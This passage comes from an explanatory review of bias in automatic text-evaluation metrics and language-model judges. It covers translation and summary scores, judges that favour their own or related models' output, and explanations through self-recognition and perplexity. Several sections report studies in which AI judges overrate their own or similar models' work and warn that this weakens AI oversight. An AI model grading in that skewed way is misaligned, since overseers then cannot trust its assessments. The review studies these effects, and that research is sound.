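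Ranking the references low is a bias only if they were good enough to rank higher. Deutsch and colleagues thought it "very likely" that the references were better than the machine outputs, but they didn't test this. Other people had rated the 2019 translations, and their findings are less favourable to the human translations than Deutsch and colleagues assumed.

WMT's official ratings put Facebook's system above the human translation for English to German and German to English, and level with it for English to Russian. Graham, Federmann and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level*, checked these results on 540 passages per language pair, collecting at least 15 ratings of each translation. In both German directions, slightly more of the system's translations than the human translations scored near the top of the scale. For English to Russian,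 there were twelve passages where the system's translation scored below 50 out of 100 and the human translation scored above 50, and no passages where the reverse was true.

The raters in those studies were mostly not professional translators. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) had translators compare the texts side by side with the surrounding sentences in view. For English to Russian, they preferred the human translation 42 percent of the time and Facebook's 34 percent, a statistically significant difference. For English to German, the figures were 37 and 35 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

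Toral's German to English test included two human translations. The two translators who judged the output found the one that WMT used as its reference no better than Facebook's machine translation. One preferred the machine 40 percent of the time and the reference 39 percent, while the other preferred the machine 46 percent of the time and the reference 42 percent. Both clearly preferred the second human translation to the machine's. The test was small, with only 317 sentences, but it suggests that the quality of a human reference depends a lot on who wrote it.

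These ratings weaken the assumption behind the 2022 experiments, but Prism-src still seems biased against human translations. If the German-to-English reference was about as good as the best system, a fair metric should have placed it near the top of the table. Prism-src placed it second from the bottom, which could be correct only if almost every entry was about as good as the best one. The English-to-Russian case is even clearer, because professionals rated the reference above the best system and Prism-src still scored it below many systems. This conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that people always translate better than machines.

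For summaries, the assumption fails badly. In the ratings that Fabbri and colleagues collected, 14 of the 17 machine entries scored higher than the references on consistency, 12 on coherence and 10 on relevance. Even LEAD-3 beat the references on all four qualities:

| Summaries | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
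| LEAD-3 (first three sentences) | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

The references are a poor sample of human summarising, so this result does not show that journalists write bad summaries. Many of them contained links and teasers for other articles, which the raters treated as invented content. Many were also incoherent because they were bullet points run together into a paragraph.

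On SummEval, averaging the four ratings puts the references 13th out of 18. QuestEval scored them below nearly all the systems, so it may have ranked them a few places too low, but its low ranking was mostly right. REALSumm can't settle the question, because its human scores come from splitting each reference into single facts and having crowdworkers check which of them a machine summary contains, as Bhandari, Gour and colleagues explain in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020). A reference contains all its own facts, so this method assumes the reference is good.

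QuestEval may also have given the references low scores for another reason. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) presents evidence that reference-free metrics for summaries and dialogue may rely on word overlap, perplexity and length. Machine summaries of that time copied heavily. In SummEval, at least 94 percent of the words in every system's summaries came from the article. A metric that rewards overlap would favour those summaries over freely worded human highlights, but it would also favour a person who copied, so the fault would not be a preference for machine text as such. Reliance on perplexity could favour machine text itself, which tends to be more predictable than human text, as the likelihood formula would lead us to expect.

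### Do the scores measure closeness to the metric's own best output?

The last experiment tested the claim that a reference-free metric favours systems that resemble its underlying model. Deutsch and colleagues used the highest-scoring outputs they had found as pseudo-references, treating them as if they were human-written references, and scored every system against them with ordinary reference-based metrics. If these scores rise and fall with the reference-free metric's scores, using that metric is much like comparing each system's output with a machine-written reference.

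They tried several reference-based metrics. BERTScore compares the words of two texts using a language model's numerical representations of them, and QAEval generates questions from the reference and checks whether the summary answers them. The table gives the correlations across systems. The pseudo-references came from beam search for Prism-src, reranking for COMET-QE and sentence selection for QuestEval.

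| Reference-free metric | Metric used with the pseudo-reference | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | BERTScore | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Prism-src | BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Prism-src | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| COMET-QE | BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| COMET-QE | BLEU | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| COMET-QE | BLEURT | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| QuestEval | QAEval | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| QuestEval | ROUGE-2 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
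| QuestEval | BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Deutsch and colleagues emphasise the highest average correlation for each metric (0.95, 0.92 and 0.88). The other correlations are mostly strong too, but they vary more. The BERTScore correlation on SummEval was only 0.19 when the QuestEval pseudo-references came from reranking BART's summaries instead of selecting sentences.

Deutsch and colleagues take the correlations as support for their claim that a metric penalises text that is better than its own best output. This would explain why the human translations scored low on Prism-src.

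But the correlation would be high even if the metric had no bias. A perfect metric would favour systems that resemble its best output, because those systems would be better. An imperfect metric whose best output is merely decent would do the same, as long as the systems in the test differ enough in quality.

In some language pairs, such as Kazakh to English, the systems differed enormously. Prism-src scores for that pair ran from about −5.1 to −0.5, and the BLEURT correlation was 0.98. A terrible translation is unlike any sensible pseudo-reference, so a few weak systems can produce a high correlation by themselves. French to German had the narrowest range of scores, about −1.1 to −0.4, and a BLEURT correlation of 0.16. The BERTScore correlation for that pair was still 0.82, so a narrower range doesn't remove the relationship altogether.

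The experiment lacked a comparison that could separate the two explanations. Deutsch and colleagues could have repeated the calculation with the human references in place of the pseudo-references. If Prism-src's scores had correlated much more strongly with similarity to its own output than with similarity to the human translation, that would have pointed to a bias in the metric towards text like its own. A better test would have used the existing human ratings to check whether, among systems of equal quality, those closer to the pseudo-reference scored higher.

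The correlations therefore show that systems resembling a metric's best output tend to score well on it, but not that they score higher than their quality warrants. That is why Agrawal and colleagues could find no sign that similarity distorted Prism-src's rankings, and Deutsch and colleagues could reply that the bias exists even if it did no harm in that test.

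## Does the preference grow with similarity between the metric's model and the system it scores?

Researchers have to separate similarity from quality to test whether a metric overrates systems that resemble its own model. The first direct test, on translation, found no such bias. Most later tests, on summaries and on language-model judges, did find it, and the best-controlled ones measured an effect of a few percentage points.

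### Translation systems close to the scoring model

Agrawal and colleagues scored the systems from WMT's 2019 task, the same data that Deutsch and colleagues later used. Their metric worked like Prism-src but used a model twice as large, with 1.8 billion parameters. Its average system-level correlation with the human ratings was 0.883. BLEU, which compares output with human references, reached 0.911, and the difference was not statistically significant.

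They also compared the metrics on 885 pairs of systems between which human raters had found a significant difference. The translation model ranked 88 percent of these pairs correctly and BLEU 87 percent. The translation model also ranked more pairs incorrectly (61 against 37), because BLEU more often showed no significant difference. The translation model's own translations had BLEU scores around the median of the competing systems for most language pairs.

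To check for favouritism, Agrawal and colleagues measured how close each system was to the scoring model using *cross-BLEU*, which is BLEU with another system's output in place of the human reference. For each language pair, they took the systems closest to and farthest from the scoring model and compared the metric's ranking of them with the human ranking. A biased metric should rank the closest system too high and the farthest too low. The metric ranked both kinds of system sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they found no evidence of a strong bias.

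They suggested that the scoring model was too different from all the other systems to favour any of them. To check, they computed each system's average cross-BLEU with all the others. For most language pairs the scoring model was an outlier, and the few systems that differed even more from the rest were mostly online services or rule-based programs. The scoring model probably stood out because it was trained on 39 languages at once.

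If that explanation is right, the test had little chance of finding a bias, since no system was very close to the scoring model. It also included only two systems per language pair. The result shows that a distant model can score fairly, but not what happens when the model is close to the system it scores.

Two other experiments by Agrawal and colleagues give a little evidence about scoring models that are close to the systems they score. In one, they trained the scoring model on the data WMT had supplied to the competitors. The correlation with human ratings was 0.840, compared with 0.858 for the same model trained on Prism-src's data and 0.867 for the model trained on both. Shared training data therefore did no clear harm, and they attribute the lower figure to the WMT data not having been cleaned.

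In the other, they scored English-to-German systems with a model similar to the winner of that year's competition. Its scores correlated much better with the human ratings (0.913) than the multilingual model's did (0.730). But a bias towards the best systems wouldn't harm the ranking, so this result doesn't rule out such a bias.

Deutsch and colleagues replied that a metric can favour text from systems similar to its own model and still rank systems correctly. Suppose three systems should score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and the metric adds 0.05 to the weakest because it resembles the scoring model. The metric is biased, but the ranking is still right because 0.65 is below 0.70. If the weakest system should have scored 0.68, the same 0.05 would raise it to 0.73 and wrongly put it in second place.

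The reply is logically sound, but it relied on the pseudo-reference correlations, and neither side had measured how much similarity raises a system's score when quality is held constant.

### Summaries scored by the model that wrote them

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested this more directly by having the same models write summaries and score them. They used BARTScore and two similar metrics, T5Score, which runs on Google's T5, and GPTScore, which runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Varying the models' size and training gave 18 evaluators. Each scored summaries of 500 articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection and 500 from XSum, a news collection with one-sentence summaries.

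Each evaluator scored every summary twice, once against the source article and once against a human-written reference. Each evaluator's scores were then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and arranged in a grid of evaluators and generators. Scores tended to be highest where the evaluator and generator were the same model, and this tendency was much stronger without references. T5 models, except those trained on XSum, also scored higher as a group with T5Score than with the other metrics. GPT models likewise scored highest with GPTScore.

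The likelihood formula predicts this result, since a model usually assigns high probability to its own text. All the evaluators scored the same summaries, so differences between evaluators can't come from differences in the quality of the text. However, because each evaluator's scores were rescaled, they don't show how large the effect was in terms of quality.

Summary length is a possible confounder. BART models without training in summarisation wrote the longest summaries and got high scores from both BARTScore and GPTScore. Most versions of both metrics gave longer summaries higher scores, but only when used without references. Length could therefore partly explain BARTScore's high scores for BART. It is the more likely explanation for GPTScore's, since GPTScore doesn't share an underlying model with BART.

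Liu and colleagues then compared the scores with expert ratings in SummEval. None of the evaluators agreed strongly with the experts, with rank correlations from 0.02 for the basic BART model to 0.45 for a small T5 model trained on news summaries. Only some versions of T5Score ranked T5 first among the generators, while the experts had rated BART's summaries slightly higher than T5's (4.56 against 4.46 out of 5). This fits self-preference, but the sample was small, and Liu and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from the correlations.

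### Shortcuts that can pass for similarity

Length is a *spurious correlate*, a property that correlates with quality in one set of texts but not in general. A metric can rely on such a property and still do well in tests. Durmus and colleagues give the example of a test set of professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would do very well on it without being able to judge anything else.

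One study compared FactCC and DAE, two metrics that check whether a summary is faithful to its article, with a crude measure called density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Density does not measure whether the reworded parts are true, but its correlation with human ratings was about the same as DAE's and higher than FactCC's. Both metrics also correlated more strongly with density than with the ratings. DAE's correlation was 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the ratings, and FactCC's was 0.59 and 0.36.

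The weakness became obvious among the best systems of the time, which reworded the article while staying faithful to it. The table shows how often each score ranked two systems in the same order as the human raters did.

| Score | All systems (%) | Faithful systems that reword (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81 | 40 |
| FactCC | 79 | 38 |
| DAE | 80 | 38 |
| New metric trained to ignore density | 85 | 59 |

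The existing metrics did worse than guessing on the second group. Durmus and colleagues built the new metric by training a model to judge faithfulness while penalising it if density could be predicted from its internal representation of the text. Without the penalty, the same model got only 28 percent right in the second group, so much of the error came from relying on copying.

Similar shortcuts have been found in dialogue metrics. On one collection of conversations, the metric USL-H had a correlation of 0.51 with reply length and 0.50 with human ratings. Another, MAUDE, had a correlation of 0.37 with perplexity and 0.30 with the ratings.

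Shortcuts like these can look like a preference for similar models. Models with the same design and training data tend to write at similar length and copy similar amounts of text. If a metric rewards copying and its underlying model also copies a lot, systems that resemble the model will score well. A plot of scores against similarity would then show a clear upward trend, even though copying caused it.

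Perplexity computed by a metric's own model directly measures how far a text is from what that model would write. Controlling for it would remove part of the effect under study, whereas controlling for length or copying removes a rival explanation. Durmus and colleagues computed perplexity with a separate GPT-2 model, so their result shows a preference for predictable text in general.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

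Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, moved the question to language-model judges. They measured similarity by whether two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong answers. Counting agreements isn't enough, because two unrelated models that each get 90 percent of the questions right will both be right on 81 percent of them by chance. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

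similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same average probability of a correct answer would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and the maximum is 1.

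One of their examples has two questions with two options each. The first option is correct for question one and the second for question two. Model 1 gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on question one and 0.8 on question two, and model 2 gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The models agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on question one and 0.56 on question two, so the observed agreement averages 0.61. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The similarity is then 0.105 / 0.495, or about 0.21. The score is higher because both models lean towards the same wrong answer on question two.

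Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model 51 percent.

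Some of that correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained statistically significant for each. In their regressions, a model that was 0.1 more similar to the judge than an equally accurate model scored about 4 to 12 percentage points higher. The effect was generally larger for small judges.

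A likely reason is that a judge without a reference answer checks an output against what it learned in training, so it accepts errors that it would make itself. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* draws the related conclusion that agreement between a judge and a related model doesn't count as independent confirmation.

 The same 2026 paper notes that two models may also agree because both met the test questions in training.

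The control for accuracy isn't perfect. Instruction-tuned Qwen and Gemma models did better on free-text answers than their multiple-choice results suggested, and five of the nine judges came from those two families. Those judges may have given models from their own families higher marks partly because those models' answers were better. This can't explain the whole effect, because the three Llama judges and the Mistral judge showed it too. The experiment also concerns right and wrong answers, so it provides little evidence about style. Goel and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity causes higher marks.

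They also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones make more similar mistakes. If that continues, it will become harder to find a capable judge that is unlike the systems it scores.

### Is it the author or the difficulty?

A judge scoring its own answers is the extreme case of similarity. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the measured preference for a judge's own answers has nothing to do with who wrote them. The paper examines cases where a judge tended to vote for its own answer even though a competitor's was better. The judge may be guessing in these cases, because models are often bad at judging the questions they answer badly, but researchers usually count such votes as self-preference.

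To separate the two, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the competitor, and asked the judge to vote again. They counted only the difference between the two votes as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, on average 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference also occurred with the other model's answer.

Some self-preference remained in translation. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters gave its own inferior German-to-English translations a 42.4 percent chance of winning, only 3.1 percentage points above the figure for other models' inferior translations. The difference was also 3.1 points for a Qwen judge and 8.1 for a Gemma judge. On news summaries, by contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for those of other models, though each result rests on between 59 and 173 summaries.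 For both tasks, other language models decided which text was inferior, which is a weaker standard than human ratings.

This method tests whether a judge prefers its own text, but it could miss a preference for text from similar models. The replacement answer may come from a model closely related to the judge. If the judge favours such models, the replacement also gets more votes, and the subtraction removes the effect that Deutsch and colleagues predicted.

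### Comparing judges on the same text

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges prefer text from related models, using four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge scored its own text, so any preference for its own family had to be for a related model's text.

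They first showed that answer quality easily distorts the obvious measure of bias, which compares a judge's support for its own model family with its support for the others. By this measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and the measured bias had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

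The corrected measure keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0 percent of the support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4 percent from the other three, a gain of 7.6 points. The gain was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7 across the four models. Controlling for length and a general measure of style didn't reduce the effect, and neither did controlling for human preferences on a subset of 248 comparisons. However, the human annotators often disagreed, so small differences in quality could have gone unnoticed.

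Awuni and colleagues also measured the likelihood that judges assigned to the texts. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from a judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families, which correspond to typical token probabilities of one in two and one in four. When the researchers accounted for this difference, the family effect in their statistical model shrank by 61 percent. Predictability may therefore explain much of the preference, even though a judge gives a verdict and not a probability. They warn that this doesn't prove causation, because a judge could find a text predictable and also value it for some other reason.

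Other 2026 tests give mixed results:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own model's answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This included judges whose answers were among the weakest.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly more lenient towards their own families, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how good each model's answers were.
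- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. Models based on Qwen favoured one another in 9 of 12 pairings, which is weak evidence, since 12 coin tosses give nine or more heads about 7 percent of the time.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores and the scores of unrelated judges, and found no family preference for Llama, Qwen or Sarvam. The largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations.

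*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also reports no consistent family advantage, but its results are less clear-cut. On accuracy, GPT-5.4 scored 0.73 with the GPT-5.4 judge and 0.67 with the Gemini judge, while Gemini scored 0.90 with the Gemini judge and 0.85 with the GPT judge. These gaps of 6 and 5 points are close to the average that Awuni and colleagues found. On description quality, however, the GPT judge scored GPT's work lower than the Gemini judge did. With only two judges, it is hard to tell a small preference from noise.

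A preference of this size could explain why Agrawal and colleagues saw no harm to their rankings. It would seldom reorder systems that are far apart in quality, but it could easily reorder close ones. Awuni and colleagues compared their average gain of 6.7 points with the gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which a language model judges chatbots. Eight of the nine gaps were smaller, and the median gap was about 1 point. This comparison is rough because the two numbers measure slightly different things. But when Awuni and colleagues changed their panel so that one judge was related to one of the competitors, 18.5 percent of the pairwise results differed from those of a balanced panel.

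## Do language models used as judges prefer machine writing to human writing?

Language-model judges have scored machine writing above human writing in tests on news summaries, literary translations, short stories and research papers. People who read the same texts sometimes preferred the human versions and sometimes saw little difference. The likelihood formula cannot directly explain these results, because a judge gives a score rather than the probability of the text.

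*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 a task description and some criteria, has it write out its own evaluation steps, and asks for a mark from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the possible marks, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one. If it would give a summary a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the score is 4.4. These are probabilities of marks rather than of the summary's words, so a summary with very surprising wording can still score 5.

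Familiarity could still affect the score. The model that grades a text can also write one, and its developers have usually trained it to produce answers of a certain kind. Liu, Iter and colleagues suggest that such a model may use the same criteria for quality when it grades as when it writes. A summary in the model's own style would then meet those criteria well, whoever wrote it. The model may also give lower scores to unusual wording that it would be unlikely to produce.

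### News summaries

*G-Eval* contains one of the earliest tests. Other researchers had paid freelance writers to summarise news articles and asked people to compare these summaries with ones by GPT-3.5. Liu, Iter and colleagues grouped the pairs by whether people had preferred the human summary, preferred the GPT-3.5 summary or rated the two equal, then had GPT-4 score every summary. On average, GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher scores in all three groups, including the one where people had preferred the human summaries.

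The human preferences are an unreliable standard, though. The people comparing the summaries agreed barely more than chance (0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so many summaries in the "human preferred" group may have been no better than the alternatives. But such low agreement also suggests that people saw little overall difference between the two sets, and if so, an unbiased judge should have scored them about equally.

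*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) compared summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model with the human summaries in the CNN/Daily Mail and XSum datasets. All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was the human one. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the human summaries may have been worse. Expert raters in SummEval gave the CNN/Daily Mail references low scores, and Panickssery and colleagues asked people to compare the machine summaries only with one another.

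### Literary translation

Published translations of novels are a better test, because a professional wrote the human text with care. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, collected 188 paragraphs from classic and contemporary books, with verified published translations between English, German and Chinese. They added translations by nine machine systems and prompted GPT-4o mini to find errors and grade their severity. They also tried a version of the prompt adapted to literature, and two sizes of XCOMET, a trained metric. The table shows how often each evaluator ranked the human translation above the best machine systems, with ties counted against the human version.

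| Evaluator | Human translation ahead (%) |
|---|---|
| Professional translators, rating from 0 to 6 | 94.4 |
| Students, choosing the best and worst version | 82.1 |
| Students, marking errors | 42.7 |
| Students, rating from 0 to 6 | 42.5 |
| XCOMET, larger version | 21.3 |
| XCOMET, smaller version | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, literary prompt | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, original prompt | 5.4 |

Only four professionals took part, and they rated only a sample of the texts, so the 94.4 percent is imprecise. But the judge's figure is so far below even the students' that the imprecision hardly matters. Ties don't explain the gap either. Averaged over all the texts, the students' error marks ranked the human translators first and GPT-4o second, while the judge with the literary prompt ranked GPT-4o first, Google Translate second and the human translators third. GPT-4o mini is closely related to GPT-4o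 but not to Google Translate, so the judge's preference wasn't only for its own model family.

The same judge agreed with the students' error marks better than any other automatic metric did, mostly because it found accuracy errors. Its rank correlation with the students was 0.44 to 0.50 for accuracy, but only 0.15 to 0.30 for style and less than 0.1 for terminology.

The preference for machine translations may have a cause unrelated to familiarity. Literary translators sometimes leave something out or change a meaning slightly to make a sentence work, and the professionals in the study objected to counting such choices as errors. The human translations were also the least literal, with the sentence structure least similar to the source and the fewest words shared with the other versions. A judge that mainly checks accuracy will tend to favour a literal translation, even if it has no bias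 towards machine text.

Later work on literary translation has found the same pattern. *LiTransProQA*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, reports that existing metrics tend to rate machine translations above those by experienced professionals, and proposes a judge that works through a set of questions instead. Readers still prefer human translations, according to *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026).

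### Does training on human ratings help?

If a metric is trained on ratings that include high marks for human translations, its training data contains examples of good writing that a machine would not have produced. This may be why COMET-QE ranked the human references higher than Prism-src did.

The literary results are consistent with that. The larger XCOMET put the human translation ahead about twice as often as the best version of the judge did, but still for only about a fifth of the paragraphs. XCOMET also differs from the judge in many ways besides its training. The larger XCOMET agreed less with the students' error marks and tended to give longer translations lower scores.

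A trained metric can't learn a distinction its raters didn't make. In the literary study, students put the human translation ahead 82 percent of the time when they chose the best version, but only 43 percent of the time when they marked errors. A metric trained on error marks like theirs would learn that good human and machine translations are about equal. So it matters who gave the training ratings and how, as well as whether the ratings include human text.

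### Short stories

In the literary study, people clearly preferred the human text. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested a case where people mostly saw no difference between human and machine writing. They took 100 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 write 20 stories each. Without knowing who had written the stories, 115 people rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, rated the same stories on those scales.

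The table shows the average score of the machine stories minus that of the human stories, so a positive number means the machine stories scored higher.

| Quality | Gap in people's ratings | Gap in the judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.39 |
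| Value | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Overall creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |

People's ratings differed significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the machine stories. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11. It gave every machine story the full 5 points on six qualities, including originality and overall creativity, so those scores would not help a developer compare the five models.

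The full marks also make the gaps hard to compare. The judge's gap between machine and human stories was larger than people's on nine qualities, but not on elaboration or overall creativity. On those two, the judge gave the human stories 4.86 and 4.90, so it could not score the machine stories much higher. The judge probably does overrate the machine stories, but these ratings can't show by how much.

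The study's design may also have hidden a difference that people would otherwise have noticed. Raters could read the stories in English or Italian, and Tutone and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the human stories into Italian. Those who chose Italian therefore read a machine's wording of the human stories, and 105 of the 115 raters were native Italian speakers. Each story also got only about two ratings, and the human and machine stories were written for different prompts.

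### Essays and research papers

People can also prefer machine writing, depending on what they are asked to reward. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed marks that three Korean language and literature students had given to 30 Korean essays. The 24 essays by four models averaged 71.8 out of 100, and the six by school students averaged 53.4. Two formal criteria, spelling and suitable register, made up 45 percent of the gap. The school students scored higher than all four models on creativity of content and natural Korean phrasing, although the markers agreed poorly on those criteria.

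The sample is tiny, and the readers had helped to design the marking scheme after learning who had written an earlier set of essays. But the study does show that a judge which ranks machine essays above student essays may agree with human readers, who will do the same if the scheme gives many points for correct form.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers. They took 100 papers that researchers had submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics. Three models then scored each paper from 1 to 10 in a simulated review process with an acceptance threshold of 6.

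| Reviewer model | Average, human papers | Average, machine papers | Human papers accepted (%) | Machine papers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47 | 71 |

The machine papers reported experiments that nobody had run. Li and colleagues had the model predict the results and capped each predicted improvement at what the matching human paper had achieved. The reviewer models read only the papers, so they could not check whether the experiments had been run. They could still judge human papers reasonably well, as GPT-5.5's scores predicted the conference's real decisions for 80 of 100 papers on a separate test. A judge can therefore do well on human papers and still misjudge how they compare with machine papers.

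Annotators with graduate-level training in computer science compared the 15 pairs in which the reviewer models had favoured the machine paper most. They chose the human paper in 56.7 percent of their judgements and the machine paper in 33.3 percent. Some disagreement was likely on these extreme pairs even if the models were unbiased, because an unbiased judge's strongest preferences would partly be mistakes. The result is weak evidence about the other 85 pairs.

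In another experiment, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the results and other content the same. Once it had rewritten 40 percent of the text, the average review score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain similar in size to the score gaps between the human and machine papers. The rewriting also made the style more like that of the machine papers in several ways. Nobody checked whether it made the papers clearer, which would justify a higher score.

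Human-written papers may score lower partly because of their subjects. Papers on the failures or risks of AI models scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even when human reviewers at the conference had given both the same score. Li and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train models to respond positively. The judge would then be biased against critical writing rather than human writing, though human authors would still lose points.

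### Does the judge recognise its own text?

One proposed explanation is that judges favour text they can identify as their own. Panickssery and colleagues use *self-recognition* to mean a model's ability to pick out its own output more often than chance, which doesn't imply any sense of self. When they showed GPT-4 two summaries and asked which was its own, it was right 73.5 percent of the time.

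"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tested whether models prefer their own summaries because they can recognise them. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained on up to 500 examples of choosing their own summary from a pair, which raised their accuracy above 90 percent. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them when asked which summary was better. The same linear relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels.

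They then ruled out the explanation that training had made the models' own summaries better, because on average the judges slightly preferred the summaries written by the untrained models. In a further test without training, they labelled each summary with its author, sometimes swapping the labels. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as theirs. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and for Llama 2 on both collections, the labels made no clear difference.

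These experiments are suggestive, but they can be read another way. A model trained to answer "which of these is yours?" may give the same answer to a different question about the same pair of texts, even if recognition plays no part in ordinary judging. Swapping the labels shows that a judge can react to being told who wrote a text, not that it can work out the author from the text.

Self-recognition is also a poor explanation for preferences between machine and human text in general. The story judge had written none of the stories. GPT-5.5 and Gemini favoured papers by DeepSeek models, and GPT-5.5's average gap was about twice the DeepSeek reviewer's. The explanation would work only if judges recognised machine writing in general. There is some support for this, since all three models tested by Panickssery and colleagues found it easiest to tell their own summaries from human ones, and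 Llama 2 could not tell its own from the GPT models'.

### Or does it favour predictable text?

The other explanation is closer to the likelihood formula. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that a judge favours text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it, and that its own text happens to have low perplexity. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models.

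One study measured self-preference by comparing language models' judgments with human votes. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight models tested. Three of the models had slightly negative differences, meaning that they underrated their own answers.

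The 52 points probably overstate GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons that had a winner. The other 278 probably include many close or careless votes, which even an unbiased judge would disagree with more often.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by how much they differed in perplexity to the judge, and compared the judge's choices with people's. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. This would be expected if judges favour familiar text, but not if they favour text they recognise as their own.

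The main gap in this evidence is that Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference. From a few examples, they suspected that GPT-4 favoured answers that followed patterns typical of its own, such as stating that it is a language model before answering. None of the answers in the test came from people, so it provides no direct evidence about human writing.

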